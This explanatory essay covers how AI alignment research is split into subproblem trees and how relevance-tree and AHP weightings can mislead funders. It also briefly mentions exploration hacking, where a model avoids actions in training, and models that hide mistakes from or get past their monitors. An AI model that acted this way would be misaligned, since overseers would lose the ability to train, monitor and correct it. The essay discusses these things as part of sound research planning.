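# Breaking AI alignment into a tree of subproblems to decide where research effort goes

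## Alignment as a tree of subproblems

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is very capable. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and a system can learn aims that match the intended ones in every case the developers tried but differ in other cases. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the end of a maze, and a red arrow marks the end of every training maze. If the arrow is somewhere else in a new maze, the program may head for the arrow instead of the end. Alignment researchers want to rule out mistakes of this kind in systems powerful enough to do lasting damage.

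AI alignment is too large a problem for anyone to attack whole, so researchers divide it. A subproblem tree is a diagram with the goal at the top and successively smaller subgoals beneath it. The undivided items at the bottom, called leaves, are pieces of research that someone could do and a funder could pay for. A goal that needs all of its subgoals is an AND node, as when a bridge needs foundations, a span and approach roads. A goal that needs only one of them is an OR node, as when a bridge, a ferry or a tunnel would each get people across a river. The difference matters when allocating research effort, because work on the span is wasted if the foundations are never built, while work on a ferry is useful in case the bridge fails.

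### Christiano's tree of 2019

Paul Christiano presented a tree of alignment subproblems at the Effective Altruism Global conference in 2019, and later writers copied and amended it. Christiano took a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, according to the interview podcast AXRP (2021). He posted the slide of the tree online as *AI alignment landscape*, noting that "the highlighted boxes are where I spend most of my time." The table traces the tree from the top down to his own work.

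| Goal | Branch leading to Christiano's main work | Other branches |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI go well | Make AI aligned | Make AI competent; cope with the impacts of AI |
| Make AI aligned | Reduce the alignment tax | Pay the alignment tax |
| Reduce the alignment tax | Make existing algorithms alignable | Advance algorithms that are easier to align |
| Make existing algorithms alignable | Learning | Planning; deduction |
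| Align learning | Outer alignment | Inner alignment |
| Outer alignment | Go beyond the teacher | Learn from the teacher |
| Go beyond the teacher | Build a better teacher | Extrapolate from the teacher; infer robust preferences |

The top fork separates alignment from competence, and it depends on a narrow definition of alignment. For Christiano, an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant who buys a client apples, mistakenly thinking the client prefers them to oranges, is still aligned, because the definition covers only motives. Knowledge and skill fall under competence, which most AI research already pursues. In a comment under *AI alignment landscape*, Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, gave a reason for putting competence second. A powerful system with the right motives will hopefully check with people before it does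 anything unusual and irreversible, so the reliability of its abilities matters less.

Coping with impacts covers law, policy and institutions, as well as problems between AI systems that each serve their own user faithfully. Shah defended leaving this aside too, for reasons he thought Christiano shared. He argued that aligning one system with one person is a well-defined technical problem, which researchers can study in advance without guessing what governments will do. He added that courts, regulators and police already exist to handle much of the rest, and that people with a gift for technical work should do it.

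The next fork concerns the "alignment tax", which is what is lost by insisting on an aligned system when an unaligned one would be less expensive or more capable. Society can accept the tax, if policymakers care enough or competing developers agree to bear it together, or researchers can reduce it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Alignment tax* explains that researchers can do this by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making existing ones more alignable. Christiano chose the technical side here too, and then chose to work on existing algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, leaned toward understanding AI well enough to build a kind that is easier to align, because some kinds look hard to align. A new kind of algorithm reduces the tax only if it can compete with what developers already use.

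Planning, deduction and learning are types of algorithm, or building blocks of one system, and each can go wrong differently. A planner can judge its options by the wrong standard. The deduction branch is less clear, and Christiano did little more than ask whether some version of deduction avoids alignment failures. Jack Koch wondered whether he had meant induction. Shah was fairly sure that he did mean deduction, and noted that flawless reasoning from badly chosen axioms still leads to wrong conclusions. Christiano concentrated on learning. Shah said that nothing above this fork depends on what kind of AI people build, though he was not certain that the upper levels would still make sense for, say, a powerful deductive system. Everything below the fork therefore depends on a forecast about technology.

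Christiano split the alignment of learning systems into outer alignment, which is choosing a training objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which is making sure the trained system robustly pursues that objective. He divided outer alignment into cases with a competent teacher and cases without one. Where a person can demonstrate or judge the right behaviour, a system can copy them, learn from their feedback, or work out what they seem to value and pursue that. Christiano regarded this as roughly the easy part. The hard part, and the source of the long-term danger, is when a system does things that no human teacher understands.

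Christiano listed three ways to go beyond the teacher. One is to hope that a system trained on easy cases extrapolates to hard ones, though machine learning systems have a poor record in situations unlike their training. Another is to infer what people really want from what they do, but behaviour reflects both wishes and mistakes, and no observer can separate the two without further assumptions about how people err. The third is to build a better teacher, and here Christiano spent most of his time on a method called amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI assistants and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole group, give the person copies of it and repeat the process. The main alternative is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Amplification works only if hard questions can be broken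 into easier ones whose answers can be combined, which is much the same assumption that underlies dividing alignment into a tree of subproblems.

The tree has different kinds of forks. Making AI go well requires competence, alignment and some way to cope with the consequences, so that fork is an AND node. Amplification and debate are alternatives, so they sit under an OR node. Paying the tax and reducing it fit neither type. Each dollar that research takes off the tax is one less that someone must be persuaded to pay, so almost any mixture of the two could work.

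### The same goal, cut differently

By the end of 2020, Koch had published his own version of Christiano's map, which he stressed was only marginally different. One of his three changes was to add a branch for "deconfusion", MIRI's word for research that makes concepts such as "alignment" clear enough to reason about. Such research doesn't solve any problem further down the tree, which may be why Christiano's tree of problems to solve had no branch for it.

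Koch also put alignment under a broader heading, delegation, which he took from Andrew Critch and David Krueger. Delegation covers any number of people handing tasks to any number of AI systems, and alignment is the special case of one person and one system. This changes where a whole class of problems belongs. Suppose two companies each run a perfectly obedient AI system, and the two systems wreck a market, or worse, by competing. In Christiano's tree, that problem falls under coping with impacts, far from his technical branches. In Koch's, it is closely related to alignment and a natural subject for technical research. Koch suspected that he and Christiano differed over priorities but hardly at all over the underlying concepts.

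The remaining change concerned inner alignment. Koch adopted it from Evan Hubinger, whose *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) contains a tree with an unusually exact rule for reading it: if researchers solve all the subproblems directly under a problem, they have solved that problem too, though not necessarily the other way round. Hubinger's tree has three main parts:

- outer alignment, meaning roughly that the training objective, perfectly pursued, would produce good behaviour;
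- objective robustness, meaning that the goal the system appears to pursue agrees with the training objective;
- capability robustness, meaning that the system pursues its apparent goal competently even in unfamiliar conditions.

The first two together give a system that is trying to do the right thing, and with capability robustness the system does it. Inner alignment, in Hubinger's strict sense, is one way of getting objective robustness, and it applies only to systems that run a search for ways to reach a goal of their own. Koch therefore corrected Christiano, who had used "inner alignment" to mean objective robustness.

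Hubinger then rearranged his diagram to group objective robustness and capability robustness under the heading "robustness", with outer alignment beside it. He kept every definition and intended the two diagrams to be equivalent. They are logically equivalent, since all three requirements must hold however they are grouped. But people who use the diagrams to decide where to work may still draw different conclusions from them.

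### Explaining, dividing and allocating

People draw subproblem trees for three purposes, of which explanation is the least demanding. Christiano offered his slide mainly to people who wanted to understand what he was doing, and the highlighting on it showed how he spent his own time. A tree drawn to explain can have overlapping branches and vague boundaries, as long as a newcomer can see where a given paper belongs.

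Dividing work among people is more demanding, because each team needs a subproblem it can solve without constantly undoing another team's work. Good boundaries therefore follow the structure of the system, so that each subproblem ideally concerns only one or a few components, such as the training objective or the training data. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides work this way. It turns a proposal for aligning an AI system into a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. The parts of the argument that nobody can yet supply become problems for outside researchers.

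A tree of subproblems needs numbers only when it is used to allocate money or staff by weight. Planners must then decide how much each branch counts relative to its siblings. Honeywell's planners did this in the 1960s with PATTERN, a scheme for American defence and space research that gave every branch a relevance number. Few alignment trees include such numbers, but a tree can influence funding without them. UK AISI describes its purpose as breaking down the problems of alignment and then directing "resources and energy" into the mapped problems, and any such map makes the problems it includes easier to fund than those it omits.

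A tree meant to organize discussion can also easily end up setting priorities. Christiano's narrow definition of alignment was meant to let people discuss one problem at a time. The writer Wei Dai objected that it moved urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by AI systems, out of "alignment" and into "competence", where they would look less important. To Dai, even using the word in Christiano's sense felt like agreeing to his priorities. Christiano conceded part of this. He had originally written that he preferred the narrow definition partly because the excluded problems were much less urgent. He now said that he should not have written this, because priorities should not be settled covertly through definitions. He kept the category because he wanted to compare its value with that of other problems.

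The amount of detail on a branch can mislead in the same way, because a fuller branch looks more important. In its list of research areas for funding, UK AISI warns applicants not to take a longer entry as a sign of importance, because the length mostly reflects what its own teams and their collaborators have worked on so far.

### The case for decomposition

A tree of subproblems exposes gaps in research, because a listed subproblem that nobody is working on is harder to overlook than a topic that nobody has written down. UK AISI bases its research agenda on the complaint that researchers who cannot tell which problems are most critical drift towards those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter to the overall problem. But a tree exposes only the gaps that someone can already describe. Arb Research, which compiles a long survey of technical safety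 work, admits that despite its efforts the survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone could already write a paper.

Trees also let people work in parallel. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the UK team breaks a broad safety claim into parts, so that some people can work on proofs while others run experiments. One part concerns the rules of a debate between AI systems. Another concerns exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain actions during training so that training cannot reinforce them. A complexity theorist can work on the debate rules without first becoming an expert on how models behave in training. In a small field where researchers want help from established disciplines, this may be the largest practical benefit of using a tree.

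An explicit tree is also easier to criticize in specific terms than an essay that says alignment has many aspects. After Hubinger published his tree, a reader noticed that an edited version defined intent alignment and outer alignment in terms of each other, and Hubinger adjusted the wording. Another reader tested the claim that good intentions plus robust capability are enough. The reader gave the case of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system, and asked in what sense that researcher lacks capability.

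Finally, a tree connects daily work to the goal of alignment. Someone running an amplification experiment can follow the branches upwards to explain why the result would matter. They can also identify what would make it irrelevant, such as the most important AI systems turning out not to be learning systems.

Dividing a problem into parts can bring some of these benefits even when the solutions to the parts can't be combined. Scott Garrabrant's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, began with a list of desirable properties. He found methods that had one property, then methods that had several, and finally one that had them all. The finished method has no components corresponding to the items on the list, so the list worked as a guide to what to try next but would have failed as a plan for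 separate teams to build separate parts.

### Three doubts

Subproblems may depend on one another in ways that a tree diagram hides. The diagram shows that two branches serve the same goal, but not that the best solution to one depends on the solution to the other. Splitting the problem may also make it harder, as the researcher Alex Turner argues about the split into outer and inner alignment. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Turner describes the usual plan as three steps: capture what people want very precisely in a training objective, train on it, and get the system to care about nothing else. He argues that each step adds either a serious unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, researchers on both branches could do good work for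 years on problems that the split created.

The weights given to subproblems may be arbitrary because they can depend on how the subproblems are grouped. If a planner splits effort equally at each fork in the first of Hubinger's two equivalent diagrams, capability robustness receives half of the total, while outer alignment and objective robustness receive a quarter each. In the second diagram, outer alignment receives half and capability robustness a quarter, though nothing new has been learned about AI. A planner who uses expert judgement instead of equal shares may do better, but only if the experts judge the problems themselves and are not swayed by how they are grouped.

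Important advances may also come from outside the tree. Someone who plans down from the goal can include only research whose relevance is already visible, so they will tend to leave out work that is done for other reasons, or for no stated reason, and later proves decisive. Historians and research agencies have tried to measure how often this happens by tracing finished advances back to the research behind them. A funder who closely followed a good tree would have supported the research that was aimed at the eventual goal and left the rest unfunded.

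## How tree weights are calculated and what they leave out

A relevance tree has a number on every branch, and planners calculate those numbers from the judgements of experts. The usual procedure comes from Honeywell's PATTERN, which Sigford and Parvin (1965), in *Project pattern*, described as a record of the company's judgements on thousands of separate decisions. Planners choose a few criteria for comparing the subgoals of a goal and give each criterion a weight, so that the weights add up to one. Experts then take one criterion at a time and divide a single point among the subgoals, giving more to those that do better on it. If q is the weight of a criterion and s is a branch's score under that criterion, the relevance number of the branch is

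r = Σ q·s

The planner calculates a node's relevance number by multiplying its score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adding up the results. The relevance numbers of sibling nodes add up to one because the criterion weights add up to one, as do the siblings' scores under each criterion.

Suppose a funder divides alignment into three subproblems: specifying the goal, instilling it in training, and detecting failure. The funder compares them by how much harm solving each would prevent, weighted 0.6, and by urgency, weighted 0.4. All the numbers are invented.

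| Subproblem | Harm avoided (0.6) | Urgency (0.4) | Relevance number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the goal | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Instil it in training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Detect failure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

Specification has a relevance number of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 and ranks first. To compare items from different parts of a larger tree, the planner multiplies the relevance numbers along the path from the top to each item. If alignment were one branch of a plan for AI, with a relevance number of 0.7, detection's weight in the whole plan would be 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.224.

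The meaning of such a number is less clear. According to DIA's *Methodology Catalog* (1983), a guide for American military intelligence analysts, relevance can stand for a branch's contribution to the goal, the probability of achieving it by some date, or its relative cost. Shares of a budget fit the rule that siblings add up to one, but chances of success don't. If three subproblems have chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 2.2. Scaling them down to a total of one gives 0.41, 0.23 and 0.36, which are no longer the subproblems' chances of success.

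The ranking also depends on the criterion weights, even when everyone agrees on the scores. If the funder gives urgency 0.6 and harm 0.4, specification falls to 0.32, instilling stays at 0.30 and detection rises to 0.38. Specification and detection tie at 0.35 when the weights are equal, and detection leads when urgency has the larger weight. Facts about alignment research can't settle which weights to use, because the weights express what the funder cares about. For this reason Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 guide for NATO's aerospace research group, warned that a single overall relevance number may mislead, and suggested letting the decision-maker consider the weights at each important step.

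Averaging many people's judgements can hide the same disagreement. *PATTERN* (Barney and Rudolph, 1981), a note for US Forest Service planners, combined the judgements of 339 people about the uses of forest land by averaging every cell of their tables. Recreation came first with 0.24, and timber had 0.12. If one of the funder's advisers puts 0.6 on harm and the other puts 0.6 on urgency, averaging their weights produces a tie between specification and detection, even though each adviser has a clear favourite.

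### Splitting a branch

Suppose the funder now splits detection into two leaves, testing models before release and monitoring them in use, and the experts consider the two equally important. Each leaf gets 0.16, half of detection's 0.32. Detection's total stays the same because the weights of a branch's children always add up to the branch's own weight. But if the funder ranks the leaves by weight and funds them in that order, both detection leaves now come after specification (0.38) and instilling (0.30), although detection ranked second before the split.

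If a branch with relevance number r divides into n equal leaves, each leaf gets r/n. Describing a branch in more detail adds leaves, so enough detail can move any branch's leaves to the bottom of the list.

The result changes again if the funder moves testing and monitoring up a level, beside specification and instilling. Suppose the experts give each of the two the same scores they had given detection as a whole. The harm scores are then in the proportions 5, 3, 2 and 2, and the urgency scores 2, 3, 5 and 5. After the planner scales each set to add up to one, specification has a weight of 0.303, instilling 0.230, and testing and monitoring 0.233 each. Detection's total has risen from 0.32 to 0.467. Careful experts would score each part lower than the whole, so the total would not rise, but psychology experiments have found that people usually make too small an adjustment.

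The CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971) is an accidental example of the first of these problems. CIA employees filled in repeated anonymous questionnaires about what the Soviet Union would most want to improve over the next 5 to 15 years. The tree divided four missions into eleven tasks, and those tasks into 43 specific objectives. Three of the missions had three tasks each, but logistics and support had only two. In the second round, about 60% of the participants ranked logistics and support last among the missions. Yet one of its two tasks, strategic mobility, came third of the eleven when the analysts multiplied the relevance numbers in the usual way.

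The analysts blamed the shape of the tree. A task starts with about 0.5 of its mission's weight if it has one sibling, but about 0.33 if it has two. To correct for this, they divided each task's weight by the weight it would have had if every fork had split its weight equally. After this correction, strategic mobility fell from third to eighth.

The same correction works on the funder's tree. Under equal shares, specification and instilling would each have a third of the weight, and each detection leaf would have a sixth. Dividing the actual weights by those shares gives 1.14 for specification, 0.90 for instilling and 0.96 for each detection leaf, which restores the original order. But adding a worthless leaf can distort the corrected numbers. If someone adds a third leaf to detection and the experts score it at zero, testing and monitoring still have 0.16 each, but an equal share falls from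 a sixth to a ninth. Their corrected numbers rise to 1.44, which puts both above specification. A research group could therefore raise its own leaf's ranking by persuading the funder to list a worthless one beside it.

The CIA analysts also tried ranking items without scaling siblings to add up to one. Participants had given each item a priority number of up to 100, and the analysts multiplied the average numbers down each path. Strategic mobility came ninth. The results typically had a correlation of about 0.92 with the corrected ranking, but only about 0.70 with the standard PATTERN ranking, where 1 means identical rankings. The analysts suggested that scaling siblings to a total of one may throw away information that someone then has to put back. The agreement between the two alternatives is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either is right, because the study had no independent measure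 of Soviet priorities.

The choice of arithmetic can change the ranking substantially. The analysts also asked participants to answer again assuming a broad agreement to limit both offensive and defensive weapons. For the eleven tasks, that assumption changed the corrected ranking about as much (a correlation of 0.72) as the choice between standard PATTERN and the unscaled numbers did.

### Relevance and marginal value

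Relevance numbers record how much experts think each branch matters. A funder with a little more money to spend needs to know how much spending it on a particular subproblem would raise the chance of reaching the goal. This marginal value depends on how likely researchers already are to solve each subproblem, and on whether reaching the goal requires solving all of them or only one.

Suppose the chances of success are 0.9 for specification, 0.5 for instilling and 0.8 for detection, and that success on one doesn't affect the chances of the others. At an AND node, where the goal needs all three, the chance of reaching it is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. At an OR node, where any one is enough, the goal fails only if all three fail, so the chance is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.99. The table shows what happens when the funder raises one of the three chances by 0.1.

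| Subproblem | Relevance number | Chance of success | Gain at an AND node | Gain at an OR node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the goal | 0.38 | 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Instil it in training | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| Detect failure | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

At the AND node, improving instilling helps most, although instilling has the lowest relevance number. All three subproblems must succeed, so the value of improving one is the size of the improvement times the other two's chances of success. Those chances are 0.9 and 0.8 for instilling, so raising its own chance by 0.1 raises the node's chance by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. An equal improvement always adds most when made to the weakest subproblem, because it is multiplied by the higher chances of the other two.

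At the OR node the order reverses, because improving one subproblem helps only if both of the others fail. Specification and detection both fail in only 2% of cases, so better work on instilling would rarely matter. An equal improvement raises the overall chance of success most when made to the strongest subproblem, so a funder whose only aim is for one approach to succeed should back the leading one. A real funder might still support a second approach, because each additional dollar spent on the same approach often achieves less.

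The formula for relevance numbers does not account for this difference. The DIA catalogue makes the same distinction, between a "problem tree" and a "solution tree", but gives one rule for the numbers in both.

Dividing a budget by relevance can therefore waste some of it. Suppose the whole budget can raise the three chances by a total of 0.1, and the funder divides it in the proportions 0.38, 0.30 and 0.32. The chances become 0.938, 0.530 and 0.832, and the chance of success at the AND node rises from 0.36 to about 0.414. Spending everything on instilling would raise it to 0.432, so the funder loses about a quarter of the possible gain. The loss is modest here because the relevance numbers are close together, and it would be larger if specification had received most of the money.

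However, marginal value depends on what a given amount of effort achieves, and equal steps rarely take equal effort. Raising the chance for specification from 0.9 to 1.0 means removing all remaining doubt, which may be impossible. Instilling may also be the weakest branch because it is the hardest to improve. In the table, an equal step is worth 0.072 in instilling and 0.045 in detection, so detection is the better choice if the step in instilling takes more than 1.6 times as much effort. A low chance of success is a reason to look closely at a subproblem, but the funder still has to ask whether money would help.

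The best use of money also changes as research progresses. If instilling reaches 0.9 while the others stay where they are, raising specification or instilling by another 0.1 adds 0.072 to the chance of success, while raising detection by 0.1 adds 0.081. Detection is then the best use of money, though no one has changed any judgement about harm or urgency. PATTERN allowed for regular revision of the experts' judgements, but new scores on the same two criteria would not reflect this change.

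Planners could choose better criteria for relevance numbers, such as the gain from an extra million dollars. Experts could then give scores that match marginal values at any one moment. Multiplying the scores down the path would also make sense, because the gain to the goal from a leaf is the gain to its parent, times the parent's effect on the node above, and so on up the tree.

But the rule that siblings add up to one still causes trouble, because the scaled weights show only how siblings compare with one another, not how much any of them is worth. One unit of improvement in an item adds 0.40, 0.72 or 0.45 to the AND node above, depending on the item, and 0.10, 0.02 or 0.05 to the OR node. After each set is scaled to add up to one, the best item has a weight of 0.46 at the AND node and 0.59 at the OR node. If the two nodes stood side by side with equal weight in a larger tree, a planner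 would put the OR item first, although an equal improvement in the AND item does about seven times as much for its own node.

### Rank reversal

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, is the best-known relative of the relevance tree. It uses the same weighted sums but takes its scores from comparisons between pairs. Experts might judge that, compared with specification, instilling is 1.5 times as urgent and detection is 2.5 times as urgent. AHP turns these ratios into urgency scores of 0.2 for specification, 0.3 for instilling and 0.5 for detection. Critics of AHP found that adding an option can reverse the order of two existing options. This fault also applies to relevance trees, because it depends on scaling that both methods use.

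Suppose the funder adds a fourth item, keeping a public log of failures. The experts consider it exactly as urgent as detection, but it avoids so little harm on its own that its harm score rounds to zero. The log is no better than detection on either criterion, so it gives no reason to change how detection compares with instilling. The experts stand by all their earlier comparisons.

The harm scores stay the same. The urgency scores must still sum to 1, so giving the log 0.333 reduces the others from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.133, 0.200 and 0.333. The relevance numbers are now 0.353 for specification, 0.260 for instilling, 0.253 for detection and 0.133 for the log. Detection was ahead of instilling by 0.32 to 0.30, and is now behind it.

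Detection had led instilling by 0.2 on urgency, which gave it an advantage of 0.08 after multiplying by the weight of 0.4. It trailed by 0.1 on harm, a weighted disadvantage of 0.06. Adding the log reduced the urgency lead to 0.133 and the weighted advantage to 0.053, but left the disadvantage on harm unchanged. This had the same effect as cutting the weight on urgency by a third, though the planner never decided to do that.

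Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, started the debate over such reversals with an example that added a copy of the top option to the list. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, showed that rankings can change without a copy. In his example, two options tie until a third is added that is no better than the first on either criterion, which puts the second ahead. Scaling multiplies all the scores under a criterion by some factor, and a new option usually changes that factor by different proportions for different criteria. Schoner showed that the old options are guaranteed to keep their relative standing only if all the factors change in the same proportion.

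*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) notes that removing a criterion can also change the ranking, even if all the options score the same on it. Suppose urgency had two parts of equal weight: how soon the danger arrives, with the urgency scores in the table, and public concern, on which the three subproblems score the same. Instilling would then have 0.307 and detection 0.287. If the funder drops public concern because it doesn't distinguish the subproblems, all of urgency's 0.4 goes to the timing of the danger, and detection moves ahead, 0.32 to 0.30.

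Saaty's side accepted that reversals happen but denied that they are always mistakes. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, Saaty argued that rank is a human construct and that new options can properly change it. One of his examples is a woman choosing between two hats. She may switch from the first to the second if the shop also has a copy of the first, for fear of meeting someone in the same hat. In another, Jack is more valuable to a company than Susan because of his computer skills, until the company hires John, who has them too.

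These examples are persuasive, but they involve new information. In Saaty's figures, the two hats are equally rare at first, but the second is six times as good on rareness once the copy arrives. The reversal therefore comes from a changed judgement, which any sensible method would allow. Schoner answered that if scarcity matters, the planner should include it as a criterion. He also described someone who prefers tennis to golf and then thinks of hiking, which scores the same as tennis on both enjoyment and exercise. AHP may now rank golf first, although the person prefers both tennis and hiking to golf.

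Scarcity matters in research funding. A second project on detection may be worth less once the first has money, much as one employee may be worth less to a company after it hires another. But in those cases the value changes because a project was funded or a person was hired, whereas the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) can reverse a ranking as soon as someone adds an option to the list, even if nobody ever funds it.

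Saaty also gave an example in which the earlier judgements stay fixed. Product A is five times as good as B in quality, while B is three times as attractive on price. With equal weights for quality and price, A wins by 0.542 to 0.458. When Saaty added product C, which matches A in quality but is half as attractive on price, B overtook A by 0.379 to 0.338. He explained that C makes A look overpriced. Yet C's price is worse than A's, and Saaty himself reported that shops introduce a $1,000 lookalike to make a $300 product seem good value. That effect would favour A, but AHP moves the ranking towards B, the cheaper product.

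In a more recent reply, *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, Kazibudzki (2022) simulated errors in paired comparisons and argued that AHP scores are only estimates, so examples of reversal that treat them as exact are mistaken. This is a good reason to distrust a lead of 0.32 to 0.30, but the fault remains, because the reversal still occurred when Schoner assumed perfectly consistent judgements. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the more defensible position that reversals don't invalidate the method by themselves, but users need to identify the situations that suit it. AHP probably doesn't suit a list of research proposals that grows with every funding round.

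### What better questions can repair

Many of these faults come from asking experts questions that have no definite answer. In Schoner's example, a buyer values house A's location at 20, its size at 5 and its condition at 5, for a total of 30. The figures for house B are 4, 10 and 1, for a total of 15. Location is worth four times as much as size in house A, but size is worth two and a half times as much as location in house B. So the buyer can't say whether location matters more than size without naming the houses being compared.

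Schoner's remedy was to set the weights by asking about the options being compared. For houses A and B, location is worth 24 in total, size 15 and condition 6, and weights in those proportions correctly make A worth twice as much as B. A third house, C, is worth 20 for location, 2 for size and 8 for condition, which gives it the same total as A, 30. If the buyer keeps the old weights, A wrongly scores about 1.5 times as much as B and more than C. If the buyer asks again with C included, the totals are 44, 17 and 14, and the new weights give the correct relative values for all three houses.

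The funder can do the same. Adding the log raised the total urgency on the list by half, so the weight of urgency relative to harm should also rise by half. That changes the weights from 0.6 for harm and 0.4 for urgency to 0.5 each. Detection then scores 0.267 and instilling 0.250, which restores their original order, so the reversal in this case was caused by holding the weights fixed while the list changed.

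Saaty's own remedy was to rate each option against fixed standards, such as "excellent" or "poor", instead of against the other options. Adding an option then can't change the earlier ratings. But experts need experience to set the standards, and in a young field like alignment they may not have enough.

A related method compares each option with the best one under each criterion. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*, pointed to this "ideal mode" as a way to preserve rank. In the funder's tree it gives detection 0.64 and instilling 0.60, and adding the log changes neither. But if the log were twice as urgent as detection and the planner made it the new standard for urgency, detection would fall to 0.44 and instilling to 0.48, reversing their order. To prevent such reversals, the planner has to keep the old standard even after a better option appears.

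Experts can also show how much a ranking depends on their weights. In *Technology Selection for the Air Force Research Laboratory Air Vehicles Directorate*, a thesis for the US Air Force, Winthrop (1999) scored seven research programmes on a weighted tree and estimated how far the weights had to move before the ranking changed. He also ranked the programmes by benefit relative to cost. The alignment funder could use the first step to learn that the top place changes when the weight on harm falls below 0.5, and the second to see which programmes offer the most benefit for their cost.

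Even with better questions about harm and urgency, relevance doesn't measure marginal value. To estimate marginal value, the funder has to ask how likely researchers are to solve each subproblem now, how likely they would be with more money, and whether the goal needs all the subproblems or only one. The funder must then combine the answers using the rule for an AND node or an OR node, because the value of progress on one branch depends on the others, and a fixed weighted sum can't represent that. These estimates replace the relevance numbers, but the tree is still useful for listing the subproblems and showing how they combine.

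Scores also cannot make up for a missing branch. The weights in a tree add up to one whether it covers the whole problem or half of it, so the total doesn't show whether a branch is missing. The DIA catalogue warns that an omitted branch may matter more than those included, and recommends a team of experts with a wide range of knowledge.

Barney and Rudolph advised planners to keep the items in a tree separate, because people find it hard to rank items that depend strongly on one another. In alignment, that advice may be impossible to follow. Detecting failures requires a definition of failure, which comes from the people specifying the goal. A simple monitor might be enough if they express the goal as a list of forbidden actions, but detection is much harder if they express it as respect for what users would want on reflection. An expert therefore can't sensibly score the detection problem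 until they have chosen how to specify the goal.

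## When subproblems cannot be solved separately

Almost every pair of research problems is connected, so a division can be useful if the connections between its parts are weak. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. People can study such a system one part at a time with only small errors.

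Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles let heat through easily. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, after a few hours those within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough, but the rooms will still differ. After a few days the whole building will be at one temperature. So in the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only "in an aggregate way".

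If a table of heat flows between every pair of cubicles lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or small. Research teams whose subproblems depended on each other in this pattern could work alone for a while and then exchange summaries. A monitoring team might need to know how often a trained model hides its mistakes, but not every detail of the training. The teams would still have to talk eventually, because weak links matter over time, just as the small heat flows between rooms eventually bring the whole building to one temperature.

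A second example is a safe that has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough. The number of dials is the same, but the click lets the burglar confirm that one dial is right before the others are. Similarly, a subproblem in alignment is separable in practice only if researchers can recognize its solution while the other subproblems remain unsolved.

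Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, but he thought they were common in nature because complex things usually form from stable smaller ones. He compared two makers of thousand-part watches who often stop to answer the phone. One builds subassemblies of about ten parts that hold together when he puts them down, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the second man needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

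This is a good reason to expect separable parts in cells or companies, but a much weaker reason to expect them in a list of alignment subproblems, which researchers produce by dividing a goal on paper. Simon also raised a doubt about his own evidence, since we might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without separable parts. A later commentary, *Simon on complexity* (2013), called his account significantly incomplete because he never took up the theory of complex adaptive systems, in which many parts adjust to one another. A model that learns to get past its monitor is an example of such adjustment.

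### Cutting a problem where the links are weak

In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*, the architect Christopher Alexander (1964) tried to base a design method on weak links. He pictured a hundred lights, each representing one requirement of a design and lit while that requirement is unmet. Each second, a lit light has a 50% chance of going off, and a dark light has a 50% chance of coming back on if any light connected to it is lit. The second rule reflects how fixing one fault can bring back another.

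If the lights have no connections, they all go dark within seconds. If any lit light quickly relights all the others, they stay dark only when all hundred happen to go off together, which takes about 10²² years. Alexander also imagined an intermediate case of ten separate groups of ten, with strong connections inside each group. One group takes about a quarter of an hour to go dark, and the slowest of the ten would take closer to fifty minutes, so the designer still finishes the same day.

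Designers therefore need to find the real groups, and Alexander thought they usually guessed wrong. He listed 21 requirements for a kettle, such as pouring cleanly and not burning anyone. Nobody can think about 21 requirements at once, so designers sort them under headings taken from ordinary language, like safety, production and maintenance. But "safety" is also a heading for a motorway junction, and one word is unlikely to mark out a natural part of both problems. Twenty-one requirements have more than two million possible subsets, and language has names for very few of them. Headings such as "robustness" or "oversight" in a tree of alignment problems may fail to match the real groups for the same reason.

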